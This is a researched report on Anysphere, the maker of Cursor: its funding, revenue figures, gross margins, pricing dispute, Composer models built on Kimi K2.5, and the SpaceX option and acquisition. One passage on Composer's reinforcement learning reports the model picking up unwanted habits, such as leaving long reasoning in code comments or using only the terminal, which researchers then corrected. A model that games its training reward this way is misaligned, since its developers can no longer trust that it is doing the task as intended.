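Some databases nevertheless list $5.4 billion in total funding, which most likely includes the proposed $2 billion that Anysphere never received. The five rounds in the table add up to $3.373 billion. With the roughly $3 million from before the seed round, the total is still about $3.4 billion, which is the figure InforCapital gives. Adding the proposed $2 billion brings it to almost exactly $5.4 billion.

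## How fast did its revenue grow, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Anysphere's annualized revenue grew about thirtyfold, from about $100 million in January 2025 to about $3 billion in May 2026. The figures are probably about right, because investors normally see a company's accounts before they buy shares, and they kept paying more for Anysphere's. But each figure is based on a single month's sales, none is audited, and around the time of the SpaceX deal the published figures ranged from $2.6 billion to $4 billion.

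### From $100 million to $3 billion

Anysphere released the first three figures in the table below around the time of its Series B, C and D funding rounds. For the $2 billion figure, AI Productivity's *Cursor hits $2B annualized revenue run rate after doubling in three months* cites TechCrunch, which cited a source of Bloomberg's. Bloomberg also reported the $3 billion figure, on May 21, 2026.

| Reported in | Annualized revenue | Revenue in one month | Origin |
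|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $100 million | $8 million | Anysphere |
| June 2025 | $500 million | $42 million | Anysphere |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $83 million | Anysphere |
| March 2026 | $2 billion | $167 million | Bloomberg |
| May 2026 | $3 billion | $250 million | Bloomberg |

Annualized revenue grew tenfold between January and November 2025, doubling every 3.0 months on average. It then tripled in the next six months, doubling every 3.8 months. Percentage growth had slowed a little, as it nearly always does when a company gets bigger, but the company added $2 billion of annualized revenue in those six months, compared with $900 million in the previous ten.

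Growth was less even over shorter intervals, slowing mostly in the second half of 2025 and picking up again in the spring of 2026. Revenue doubled about every 2.2 months in the first half of 2025, but the next doubling took five months and the one after that took four. From March to May 2026, revenue was growing at a rate that would double it in 3.4 months.

That pickup depends on how the figures are dated. The GTM Newsletter's *Deconstructing Cursor's Growth Playbook* puts the $2 billion in February 2026, not March. If only that point moves back a month, revenue doubled in three months over the winter and had a doubling time of 5.1 months in the spring, which would mean growth was slowing. The discrepancy probably arises because some writers date a figure by the month of the sales and others by the month of the report. Bloomberg's figure came out in early March, when February was the last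 complete month. If every point in the table moves back a month, the pickup returns. AI Productivity took the winter doubling as a sign of "accelerating rather than plateauing demand", but figures dated this loosely are weak evidence for that.

Very few software companies have grown nearly this fast. GitHub Copilot, which had a head start of about two years, was at $400 million in November 2024, according to *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, Asplund's analysis for the research firm Sacra. Anysphere was at $65 million that month and passed $400 million about half a year later. Windsurf, the competitor that OpenAI tried to buy, had reached only $82 million by July 2025.

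Claude Code grew even faster than Cursor. Anthropic launched it in February 2025, and Asplund writes that it overtook Cursor in annualized revenue late that year and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anysphere took almost three years from Cursor's release to reach $2 billion.

### What Anysphere actually took in

The annualized figures allow a rough estimate of Anysphere's revenue over an actual year. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate between the points in the table, and annualized revenue in December 2025 was $1.2 billion (Asplund's figure), the twelve months of 2025 add up to about $550 million, less than half the December figure. The same method gives about $1.3 billion for the twelve months to May 2026, when annualized revenue was $3 billion.

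The gap exists because revenue grew during the year, so most months brought in much less than the last one. Growth also means that an annualized figure can underestimate the next year's revenue, because a company that keeps growing will earn more than twelve times its latest month. Anysphere would have earned $3 billion in the following year if its monthly sales had stayed flat.

That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary subscription business, at least for a few months, because most subscribers who pay $20 in May will pay $20 in June. But since June 2025 Anysphere had charged by how much people used the models, and use can fall.

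A programmer on the $20 Pro plan might use $80 worth of models in a busy month. The plan covers the first $20 and the programmer pays for the rest, so Anysphere receives $80 (leaving aside the variable bonus). It receives $40 in a quieter month with $40 of use, and $20 in a month when the programmer is on holiday. Annualized revenue from this programmer is therefore $960, $480 or $240, depending on which month is used, even though the programmer stayed on the same plan throughout.

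With a million users, most of these ups and downs cancel out. The ones that remain share a cause, such as a popular new model that everyone tries at once. The example below uses round numbers for an invented company that sells both subscriptions and extra use.

| | Ordinary month | Month with a popular new model |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $60 million | $60 million |
| Extra use | $40 million | $60 million |
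| Total | $100 million | $120 million |
| Annualized revenue | $1.2 billion | $1.44 billion |

If use then falls back, the company takes in $1.22 billion over the year, from eleven ordinary months and one strong one. Annualizing the strong month would overstate that by $220 million, because it counts the extra $20 million twelve times instead of once.

Monthly revenue from usage also depends on the number of working days. February 2026 had 20 weekdays and March had 22. If programmers ran their agents equally hard on every working day, that revenue would have been 10% higher in March from the extra days alone.

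Sources use two terms for what is clearly the same series of numbers, which obscures what the figures include. Sacra calls its Cursor figures annual recurring revenue (ARR), a measure that software companies devised for subscriptions, while other sources use "run rate", which can include any kind of sale. It isn't clear how Anysphere counted extra use in the figures it released, and this would make a real difference to how much of the $1 billion in November 2025 was likely to recur.

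### $2.6 billion, $3 billion or $4 billion?

When SpaceX announced its option in April 2026, PitchBook's analyst note *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) put Anysphere's run rate at $2 billion. Three higher figures appeared over the next two months.

- **$2.6 billion.** Barchart, a financial data site, used this number in June, in its report on the merger agreement. Its origin is unclear.
- **$3 billion.** This is the figure from Bloomberg's reporters.
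- **$4 billion.** Forbes reported it in early June, according to Kurian, in *Cursor tops $4 billion annual revenue ahead of SpaceX acquisition*, a post on a site for developers. Asplund uses it too.

Anysphere had included its earlier revenue milestones in funding announcements, but it did not do so for any of these three figures, which differ widely. Revenue of $2.6 billion a year works out to about $217 million a month, and $4 billion to about $333 million.

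The figures could all be right if they are for different months. Bloomberg published on May 21, before the month was over, so its $3 billion figure is most likely for April. If the $2 billion figure from early March is for February, March's would be around $2.5 billion. That is close to Barchart's number, which may have been out of date by June. Forbes, writing in early June, could have had the sales for May.

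The last increase, from $3 billion to $4 billion in one month, is the hardest to believe. That is growth of 33%, compared with an average of about 22% a month over the previous two months. Anysphere may have grown that fast, or it may have had one unusually strong month, which is when annualizing exaggerates revenue most.

The $4 billion figure may have only one source, because Asplund may have taken it from Forbes. Kurian's post adds little support, since it presents the $4 billion as 2025 revenue and dates Cursor's cloud agents to February 2025, months before Anysphere released them. Asplund also gets a year wrong, giving "$4B annualized revenue in 2025, up from $1.2B at the end of 2025", where the first year must be 2026.

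Sacra's estimates for earlier months also vary. For April 2025, Asplund lists $200 million, while Sacra's company profile lists $300 million. The profile puts annualized revenue at $500 million in May, a month before Anysphere announced that figure. Revenue was rising so quickly that an estimate could be a third too low after a few weeks. Bloomberg's $3 billion is the safest of the spring figures because it comes from an established news organization and is consistent with the figures before and after it.

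### Who was paying

According to Sacra, large companies brought in about 60% of the revenue. About 50,000 teams used Cursor, as did people at nearly 70% of the Fortune 1000, the thousand American companies with the highest revenue. The share was probably higher among the Fortune 500, the top half of that list, because bigger companies employ more programmers. But a company can count as a customer when only one team has signed up, so these shares are weak evidence of how many of its programmers use Cursor or how much it pays.

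Most of these companies came to Cursor through their programmers, who brought it to work on their own before their employers bought it. The GTM Newsletter calls this "developer smuggling". It reports that Anysphere reached $100 million without spending anything on marketing, and that it had no sales staff approaching potential customers until late 2025. This agrees with Truell's account of putting off sales and marketing.

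The shift toward companies is reassuring about the revenue, because they tend to leave more slowly than individuals. An individual can cancel at the end of the month and try Claude Code instead, while a large company usually signs for a year and has to put a new tool through a security review before its programmers may use it. But if the company pays by use, its bill will still fall when it uses less.

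The other 40% came from individuals and smaller companies. If that share held in the spring of 2026, they were paying about $100 million a month. At the basic price of $20 each, that would take five million subscribers, but PitchBook counts somewhat more than a million daily users in total, including those at large companies. Some subscribers certainly used Cursor only now and then, but hardly four million of them. So a good part of this money must have come from people who paid well above $20, through more expensive plans or extra use. This was Anysphere's least predictable revenue, and the kind it kept the least of after paying its model suppliers.

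Sacra also reports a forecast of more than $6 billion by the end of 2026. That was cautious compared with Anysphere's recent growth, since doubling revenue from $3 billion in May would take seven months at about half the speed at which it had been growing.

### The balance sheet

The best evidence about Anysphere's finances comes from the prospectus that SpaceX had to file in order to sell shares to the public. A prospectus describes a company's business and risks for investors, and the planned purchase of Anysphere was large enough to feature in it. According to *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises* (Garfinkle, 2026), Anysphere had $3.1 billion in assets, including $2.7 billion in cash, and about $550 million in liabilities at the end of its fiscal year.

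Garfinkle doesn't say when that year ended. Anysphere had raised only about $1.1 billion before its Series D, so it can't have held $2.7 billion in cash until the money from that round arrived in November 2025. The balance sheet therefore dates from between then and the filing in May 2026.

Anysphere's assets exceeded its liabilities by about $2.55 billion. Investors had put in about $3.4 billion by then. The difference of $800 million or so is a rough measure of what the company had lost since 2022. The actual loss could be higher, because Anysphere paid for some acquisitions with its own shares, which adds to the assets without any investor putting in cash. It could be lower if the company spent some of the money buying back shares from employees or early investors.

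A loss of that size is believable for a company that hired quickly, trained its own models and spent more on serving its customers than they paid. Contrary Research's *Cursor's $60 Billion Escape Hatch* puts its gross margin at minus 23%. With $2.7 billion in the bank, Anysphere was not about to run out of money when it made its deal with SpaceX, although it would have needed far more to build its own data centers.

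A balance sheet shows what a company owns and owes on one day, so it can't confirm an annualized revenue figure. That would take an income statement, and Garfinkle reports neither revenue nor profit for Anysphere. SpaceX's own results don't include Anysphere's sales either. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), a revised version of the prospectus from June 1, restates the company's past results to include xAI and the social network X, which it had acquired in February, but SpaceX did not own Anysphere yet.

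SpaceX's results have included Anysphere's revenue since August 14, but only within a much larger total. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2.56 billion in the second, but gives no separate number for Cursor. The total includes the computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. Anysphere belonged to SpaceX for 48 days of the quarter. At an annualized $3 billion to $4 billion, it would have added about $400 million to $530 million, or 5% to 7% of the AI revenue. An error of $1 billion in the spring figures would be too small to notice in SpaceX's total.

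The financial statements in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for that quarter, are unaudited, as quarterly statements normally are. SpaceX's accounting year ends in December, so its first audited accounts to include Anysphere will come out in 2027. They will include Anysphere's results only for the four and a half months after the purchase.

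## Why did Anysphere need its own models and more computing power?

In the quarter ending in January 2026, Anysphere's gross margin was minus 23%, according to The Information. For every $100 that customers paid, the company spent about $123 on the direct costs of serving them, largely on running AI models. Much of that money went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which sold coding agents to the same programmers.

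Anysphere responded by training its Composer models, and by April the margin was slightly positive. But Composer had started from a Chinese company's model, and Anysphere lacked the computing power to train a model from scratch that could match its suppliers' best models.

### Suppliers with rival products

Early in 2025, Anthropic called Anysphere, then its largest customer, to preview Claude Code, according to QOSHE's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article. Claude Code had a bare text interface and did not look much like a competitor to a code editor. Anthropic released it that February as a "research preview", and OpenAI relaunched Codex in April.

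Anthropic and Anysphere stayed on friendly terms for a while. During 2025, Anthropic gave Anysphere early access to its models and used Anysphere's feedback to improve them. But improvements to Claude helped Claude Code at least as much as they helped Cursor. Garfinkle says the rush to Claude Code began in May 2025, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 and its agents became more powerful.

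Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months. By February 2026, it had reached $2.5 billion and passed Cursor. Codex had reached $1 billion in January, according to Asplund.

Anthropic could also undercut Anysphere, which in Garfinkle's words paid "retail" for models that Anthropic got wholesale. Anysphere estimated in 2025 that a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription could use up to $2,000 worth of compute. Someone who had seen a different analysis said the figure was about $5,000 by early 2026. Most subscribers must have used less, and if the estimates are based on list prices, Anthropic's real costs were lower. But Anysphere had to pay those list prices, less any discount, so matching the offer could have cost it thousands of dollars a month for a single heavy user.

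The blogger ethanding, in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, puts the typical difference at about five to one per token. He argues that Anthropic kept Claude Code's margins near zero to drive out resellers like Anysphere. The prices fit that theory, but they would look much the same if Anthropic simply wanted to attract as many programmers as possible as customers.

### What a $20 subscriber could cost

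The old Pro plan included 500 requests a month for $20, but requests to Anthropic's Sonnet models counted double, so a subscriber who used only Sonnet had 250. At 2026 list prices, the plain question to Sonnet in the earlier example cost about three cents, and the agent's work on the password-reset page cost 40.5 cents. The table below applies those costs to subscribers who use all 250 requests.

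| Plain questions | Agent tasks | Model fees | Left from the $20 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | $7.50 | $12.50 | 63% |
| 200 | 50 | $26.25 | −$6.25 | −31% |
| 150 | 100 | $45.00 | −$25.00 | −125% |
| 0 | 250 | $101.25 | −$81.25 | −406% |

Anysphere starts to lose money on a subscriber at the 34th agent task. All four subscribers pay the same $20, so revenue figures don't distinguish between them. A discount from Anthropic would raise these margins, and the cost of Anysphere's own servers would lower them.

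The company's own averages were less extreme. In July 2025 it estimated that $20 covered about 225 requests to Sonnet 4, or just under nine cents each. At that rate, the old allowance of 250 requests cost about $22, slightly more than the subscriber paid. Anysphere said the vast majority of Pro users did not run out of their included use. The losses must have come mostly from a minority of heavy users, though agents made it much easier to use Cursor heavily.

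### The pricing dispute of 2025

On June 16, 2025, Anysphere replaced the 500 requests with at least $20 of model use at list prices. According to Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*, the company also lifted the limits on tool calls and gave subscribers unlimited use of Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model. Many subscribers thought "unlimited" applied to every model.

Subscribers found out otherwise when they used up the $20. One on Cursor's forum had never come near the old limit, even while carelessly telling the AI to "try harder" whenever its code failed. Another set a spending limit of $2 and used $1.50 of it in four responses. Others objected that Anysphere had changed the terms midway through a month they had already paid for.

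Anysphere apologized on July 4. In a forum post, Cursor (2025) offered full refunds to anyone who had unexpectedly paid for extra use since June 16. *The $20 AI trap Cursor didn’t warn you about* (Gülen, 2025) quotes Truell's admission on the company's blog that "we didn't handle this pricing rollout well".

The old allowance of 500 requests covered only 250 to Sonnet, because each counted double, so the new figure of 225 was a much smaller cut than several of the angriest posts implied. Subscribers who preferred cheaper models got more requests than before, since $20 covered about 550 to Google's Gemini or 650 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The change mainly hurt people who gave Claude long agent tasks, who had also cost Anysphere the most.

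Willison guessed that Anysphere had been losing money on such users, and thought that venture capital subsidies for tokens might be ending. Anysphere had not fully ended them. Another forum user reported a banner in Cursor saying that the $20 plan had saved $200 on model use that month. Anysphere had also introduced a $200 Ultra plan with 20 times as much use as Pro, worth $400 at list prices. Unless its suppliers gave it a discount of at least half, Anysphere lost money on every Ultra subscriber who used the full amount. It had little room to offer less, because Anthropic sold Claude Code with the same multiple at the same price.

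Even customers who paid for everything they used brought in little profit, because Anysphere sold extra model use "at cost". In Pike's *Spending Too Much Money on a Coding Agent*, a startup founder describes conversations with OpenAI's o3 model that averaged about $5 each, or $50 a day, and a plan to raise the firm's Cursor budget to $1,000 a month. That was far more than Cursor's $20 price, but nearly all of the extra money would have gone to OpenAI.

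The pricing also clearly showed customers what they were paying Anysphere for. One forum user asked what advantage Cursor had over buying the same model usage directly from the supplier and working in Claude Code.

### Gross margins, from slightly positive to negative and back

Anysphere has never published its gross margin, and the reported figures come from unnamed people. Ethanding's sources said the margin was slightly positive for at least the first year of reselling models, then fell after Claude Code had undercut its competitors' prices for a year. The Information's figure of minus 23% has the clearest date. Revenue in that quarter was probably a little over $300 million, so Anysphere lost roughly $70 million before paying for research, sales or offices. In March 2026 one of its backers told Garfinkle that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business", which works out to a margin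 of minus 11%.

Anysphere's true gross margin may have been worse. The Information notes that some AI startups, including Anysphere, count part of the cost of running models as marketing, which makes the gross margin look better but doesn't change the total loss.

Anysphere was already making money on business customers in early 2026 but losing it on individual subscribers, according to the Forbes article on QOSHE. Businesses then accounted for about 60% of revenue. Sacra describes them as large companies, but Forbes could not determine how much revenue came from enterprise contracts, which are contracts with large organizations. In November 2025, these contracts brought in only 13.6% of annualized revenue. Anysphere had lost just one or two enterprise customers, so they were worth pursuing, and half of its staff now worked in sales and related jobs.

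Selling to large companies improved Anysphere's margin but didn't reduce what it paid for models. It could reduce that cost only by using cheaper models, preferably its own.

### "War Time"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and many Anysphere employees tried it over the holidays. They found that a programmer could give it a general instruction and get back a finished feature, without reviewing every line. In 2024, Truell had described Cursor as "Google Docs for programmers", where people and AI refined code together. If programmers no longer needed to work on code alongside the AI, they had less reason to pay for the editor.

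On January 5, 2026, the company's leaders held an all-hands meeting with slides titled "War Time". They warned that they might scrap projects and change priorities over the next few months. The new top priority, labeled "P0 #1", was to "build the best coding model". Asplund calls this a state of emergency.

In February, more than 90 employees of Valon, a mortgage company, canceled their Cursor subscriptions and moved to Claude Code. Founders announced similar decisions on X, and Jerry Murdoch, the founder of Insight Partners, said that many of the companies he knew considered Cursor obsolete. Anysphere stopped posting daily revenue figures in its Slack channel because tracking them had become such a distraction.

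But annualized revenue doubled that winter, to about $2 billion. The share of AI-buying businesses that used Cursor fell only slightly, according to data from Ramp, a corporate card company. The six developers and founders Garfinkle interviewed all used some combination of Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and other tools. Sales had not yet suffered, so Anysphere's leaders were reacting to where they thought programming was going.

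### How Anysphere trained Composer

By the time of the "War Time" meeting, Anysphere had already released one model of its own. It built that model from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine what it produces) others can download, run and train further. Another company had therefore already paid for the long first stage of training.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Anysphere and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks explain that a model has limited capacity, so one that uses all of it for programming in Cursor can be both better at that job and cheaper to run. They add that starting with an existing model let Anysphere give users something useful quickly.

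Anysphere trained the first Composer, released in October 2025, with reinforcement learning, the same general method it used for Tab. Composer 1.5 followed in February 2026 with over 20 times as much of this training, according to Sacra. Anysphere added another training stage before the reinforcement learning for Composer 2, released in March. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the process in detail.

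Anysphere's researchers compared three Chinese open-weight models to choose a base for their own: Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. Kimi scored 83.2% on questions about programming knowledge, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did better on the other two tests, which measured how well a model kept track of edits to a file and how well it predicted Anysphere's own code. The researchers chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Anysphere's systems. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, which reduces the cost of running it.

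The model then went through continued pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it code. The first stage of training works the same way but uses much less specialized text. To check whether the extra stage helped, the researchers tried it on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, with three different amounts of training. The better a version predicted code, the more reward it earned in the reinforcement learning that followed.

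In reinforcement learning, the training system gives the model a programming task and collects several attempts at it. It rewards code that works, is concise and follows good engineering practice, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model never trains on the same task twice.

Anysphere trains Composer in a close copy of the product customers will use. Each attempt runs on its own virtual machine, with nearly the same tools that Cursor's users have, and Anysphere runs a copy of Cursor's server software to support this training.

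To save tokens, the researchers also subtracted a penalty from the reward for long attempts. The penalty grows more slowly as an attempt gets longer. With one choice of settings, the first 3 units of effort reduce the reward by 2 points, the next 5 by another 2, and the 7 after that by 2 more. Wasted steps on an easy task therefore reduce the reward sharply, but the model can still work for a long time on a hard one. Because of the penalty, the model learned to make several tool calls at once.

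Reinforcement learning can also produce unwanted habits. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using none of its tools except the terminal. The researchers added rewards to correct this behavior.

Anysphere's main advantage over other small developers was knowing how people used Cursor. It chose the mix of training tasks to match the most common requests and, according to Forbes, also used its own data in the reinforcement learning. It took the tasks for CursorBench, its private test, from its own engineers' sessions. A typical solution in CursorBench changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Anysphere's main rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, presumably learned similar things from Claude Code and Codex, so its advantage over them was probably shrinking.

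### What each version achieved

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the scores below, in percent. Where there are two numbers, the first is Anysphere's measurement and the second is the model developer's reported score. For Opus on Terminal-Bench, the first number comes from the official leaderboard instead.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 (October 2025) | 38.0 | 40.0 | 56.9 |
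| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, its base | 36.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 | 65.1 / 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 75.8 / 77.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 / 75.1 | 76.8 |

Cursor said its first Composer model was four times as fast as similarly capable models, but acknowledged in a footnote that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 outperformed it. Five months later, Composer 2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on CursorBench and came close to GPT-5.4.

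CursorBench favors Composer because Anysphere designed the test and trained the model with the same tools. Composer 2 did somewhat less well on the two public tests. It trailed GPT-5.4 on both, and it beat only one of the two Opus scores on Terminal-Bench.

The comparison with Kimi also depends on the test. Anysphere's training raised the CursorBench score by 25 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests models on fixing real software bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored less than a point above the result Moonshot reported for Kimi, and the researchers call the two models' performance "similar". So the extra training clearly made the model better at working in Cursor, but there is less evidence that it improved the model's programming in general.

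Composer 2's price was more impressive. Anysphere charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a seventh of what it had charged for Composer 1.5. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, and GPT-5.4 cost at least $2.50 and $15, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*. Anysphere made a faster version the default, which cost three times as much as the standard one but still well below Opus.

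In May 2026, a month before the merger agreement, Anysphere released Composer 2.5, which it again built on Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the new model rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in coding at a fraction of the price.

### The undisclosed Kimi base

Anysphere launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, without mentioning Kimi. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", which it said provided "a far stronger base" for reinforcement learning. Careful readers could infer that Anysphere had further trained an existing model, but not which one.

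A developer named Fynn found out within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a server on his own machine, intercepted an outgoing request and found an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5. Kimi's maker is Moonshot, a Chinese startup whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent.

People on X then began asking whether Anysphere had permission to use Kimi commercially. Several Moonshot employees posted that Anysphere had not asked them for a license, but the posts soon disappeared, according to deepakness in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*. On March 20, Moonshot's official Kimi account congratulated Anysphere and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). It said Anysphere used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". The statement settled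 the question of permission but did not explain why Moonshot's employees had seemed unaware of the arrangement.

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Anysphere, acknowledged that Composer 2 was built on a Kimi base. He said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Anysphere's own training. Aman Sanger, one of the founders, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

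The technical report names Kimi and explains why the team chose it. But it cites a web page that its authors opened on March 24, so they finished the report after the discovery, and it can't show that Anysphere had planned to disclose the base all along. The base was not a complete secret before the launch, because the Forbes article had reported two weeks earlier that Anysphere built its Composer models on Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen.

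If Robinson's figure is right, Anysphere used about three times as much compute to train Composer 2 as Moonshot had used to train Kimi. That would be a serious training effort, much more than relabeling someone else's model. However, outsiders can't check the figure, and it doesn't show how much of Composer 2's ability came from Anysphere's training. That training also depended on having Kimi as a starting point.

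The company later said that more than 85% of Composer 2.5 was its own work, according to Amplifying, a site that tracks coding tools. If this figure also refers to compute, the amount Anysphere added had grown from three times the base model's to almost six times in two months. By then, SpaceX was supplying Anysphere with compute.

The omission was embarrassing mainly because Anysphere wanted customers and investors to see it as a research lab. Building on a Chinese model may also have been awkward for an American company that sold to large corporations.

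### How dependent was Anysphere in April 2026?

The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Anysphere had reached a slightly positive gross margin thanks to Composer and cheaper outside models. Sacra gives the same explanation in almost the same words, so the two probably share a source. However, The Information also reported that the margin had recently turned positive.

An in-house model could have made the difference this quickly. Suppose all of the $123 Anysphere spent for every $100 of revenue went on outside models, and Composer could do the same work for a quarter of the cost. Moving a quarter of the work to Composer would then save about $23 and bring the margin to zero. A shift of that size is plausible because Composer was already the second most popular model in Cursor before version 2 came out.

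But 80% of Cursor's users worked with at least two families of models, according to Constellation Research. They valued the choice, and Anysphere couldn't drop Claude and GPT without giving up model neutrality, one of its main selling points. Ethanding wrote that Composer worked well for routine tasks but that the hard problems still went back to Claude. Anysphere was also still losing money on individual accounts in April.

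Anysphere had replaced some of its dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI with a less dangerous dependence on open-weight models and Fireworks. Moonshot could stop releasing new models, but it could hardly take back Kimi K2.5 once others had copies, and it had no coding product nearly as successful as Claude Code. Anthropic and OpenAI could change their prices or end access altogether, and IDC (2026) reports that OpenAI did withdraw from Cursor after the sale.

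To stop depending on those two companies, Anysphere would have had to match their best models, which required far more compute. It had trained Composer 2 on chips in three regions, and Fireworks ran the model's practice attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. The researchers saw "considerable room" for improvement and suspected that competing models of similar ability were larger than theirs.

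Anysphere had begun training a model from scratch by April, according to kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX*. The company had shown it could make budget models that improve margins, but the essay estimates that competing directly with the best laboratories would take billions of dollars of compute, assuming the chips are available at all. SpaceX's prospectus put Anysphere's cash at $2.7 billion, and the funding round that Anysphere was negotiating in April would have added about $2 billion. That would have paid for more training but still left the company far behind Anthropic and OpenAI in money and chips.

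## What were the terms of the SpaceX deal, from the April option to the closing?

SpaceX paid for Anysphere entirely in its own shares. On April 19, 2026, it obtained a call option, which gave it the right to buy the company for $60 billion. If it decided not to buy, it would owe Anysphere $10 billion. SpaceX exercised the option in June, days after listing its shares, and completed the purchase on August 14.

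The price was fixed in dollars, so the number of shares depended on SpaceX's share price just before the closing. SpaceX issued 389,289,254 shares to Anysphere's shareholders. Nearly all of the remaining value was in stock options and unvested awards for employees.

### From rented compute to a call option

Before April, SpaceX's AI business, xAI, had rented compute to Anysphere and hired two of its senior engineers, according to press reports.

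SpaceX and Anysphere signed a call option agreement and a compute agreement on April 19, and SpaceX announced the deal on X two days later. SpaceX could either buy Anysphere for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' work together, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026).

SpaceX and Anysphere had probably been negotiating since about April 10. The later merger agreement includes a sample calculation of an Anysphere share's value that assumes a closing on that date. A week after April 10, Bloomberg reported that Anysphere was in talks about a funding round at $50 billion, so the company was probably discussing a sale and an investment at the same time.

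The revised prospectus that SpaceX filed on June 1 outlines both agreements. SpaceX would supply Anysphere with computing capacity on its GPU clusters. The companies would also work together to improve existing models, including SpaceX's Grok, and possibly develop new ones. This work began well before SpaceX owned Anysphere. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* describes Grok 4.5, released in July, as a joint product.

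The option required Anysphere to sell if SpaceX chose to buy. It was exclusive, so Anysphere could not sell itself to anyone else in the meantime. Anysphere could end the agreement if SpaceX committed a material breach and did not fix it after being notified.

The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reported that the purchase was due to close within 30 days of the listing, but it closed about two months after. The 30 days may have been SpaceX's deadline to exercise the option, which it did almost immediately.

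### What the $10 billion was

The $10 billion consisted of two fees. The option agreement set a $1.5 billion termination fee, and the compute agreement added an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee". Both would be due if SpaceX ended the option agreement, or if Anysphere ended it because of a breach by SpaceX.

According to the prospectus, SpaceX would pay both the $1.5 billion and the $8.5 billion fees in cash if it had listed its shares, and in shares if it was still private. Reports described the larger fee in different ways. The Decoder, for example, called the $1.5 billion a cash fee but did not explain how SpaceX would pay the $8.5 billion, so a reader could easily think it would provide that amount in compute.

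Although SpaceX supplied the compute under the agreement, it would also owe Anysphere a fee, presumably for help with SpaceX's models. "Deferred" presumably meant that Anysphere would not be paid until SpaceX had decided whether to buy it. But $8.5 billion was two and a half times what Anysphere had raised since 2022, a lot for a few months of joint work, so the fee probably also compensated Anysphere for turning away other buyers and giving up its funding round.

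If SpaceX had walked away after the listing, Anysphere would have stayed independent and received five times as much cash as it had hoped to raise in April, without selling any shares.

### Why buying cost only $50 billion more

The $10 billion breakup fee was almost 17% of the purchase price, while such fees are usually a few percent. It was large enough to change SpaceX's decision. SpaceX would pay $10 billion if it didn't buy Anysphere and $60 billion if it did, so buying the company cost an extra $50 billion.

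The table below shows the result for different views of what Anysphere was worth to SpaceX. It leaves out the value of the joint work, which SpaceX would presumably have had either way.

| Anysphere's worth to SpaceX | Result of buying | Result of walking away | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | −$20 billion | −$10 billion | Walk away |
| $50 billion | −$10 billion | −$10 billion | No difference |
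| $55 billion | −$5 billion | −$10 billion | Buy |
| $70 billion | +$10 billion | −$10 billion | Buy |

If SpaceX thought Anysphere was worth $55 billion, it would overpay by $5 billion if it bought the company for $60 billion, but lose $10 billion if it walked away. Its decision to exercise the option therefore suggests only that it valued Anysphere at more than about $50 billion, roughly the valuation investors had been discussing in April.

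After the listing, the $10 billion would have come out of SpaceX's cash, while buying Anysphere required new shares and almost no cash. SpaceX had just lost $4.28 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder.

Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX's amended IPO filing*, thought the fees made the purchase "highly likely". Tully also suspected that SpaceX's shares were greatly overvalued. If they were worth 20% less than their market price, for example, paying $60 billion in shares would have cost SpaceX's owners only $48 billion.

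### Why SpaceX may have waited until after its listing

The merger agreement includes terms for the case in which SpaceX was still private, so an earlier purchase was possible in principle. The reasons for waiting have to be inferred, but one is fairly clear from the contract.

SpaceX signed the merger agreement after its listing, which let it value its shares at the market price. If it had signed before the listing, the contract would have used its latest quarterly 409A valuation, an appraisal that private companies use for tax purposes, mainly when they grant stock options to employees.

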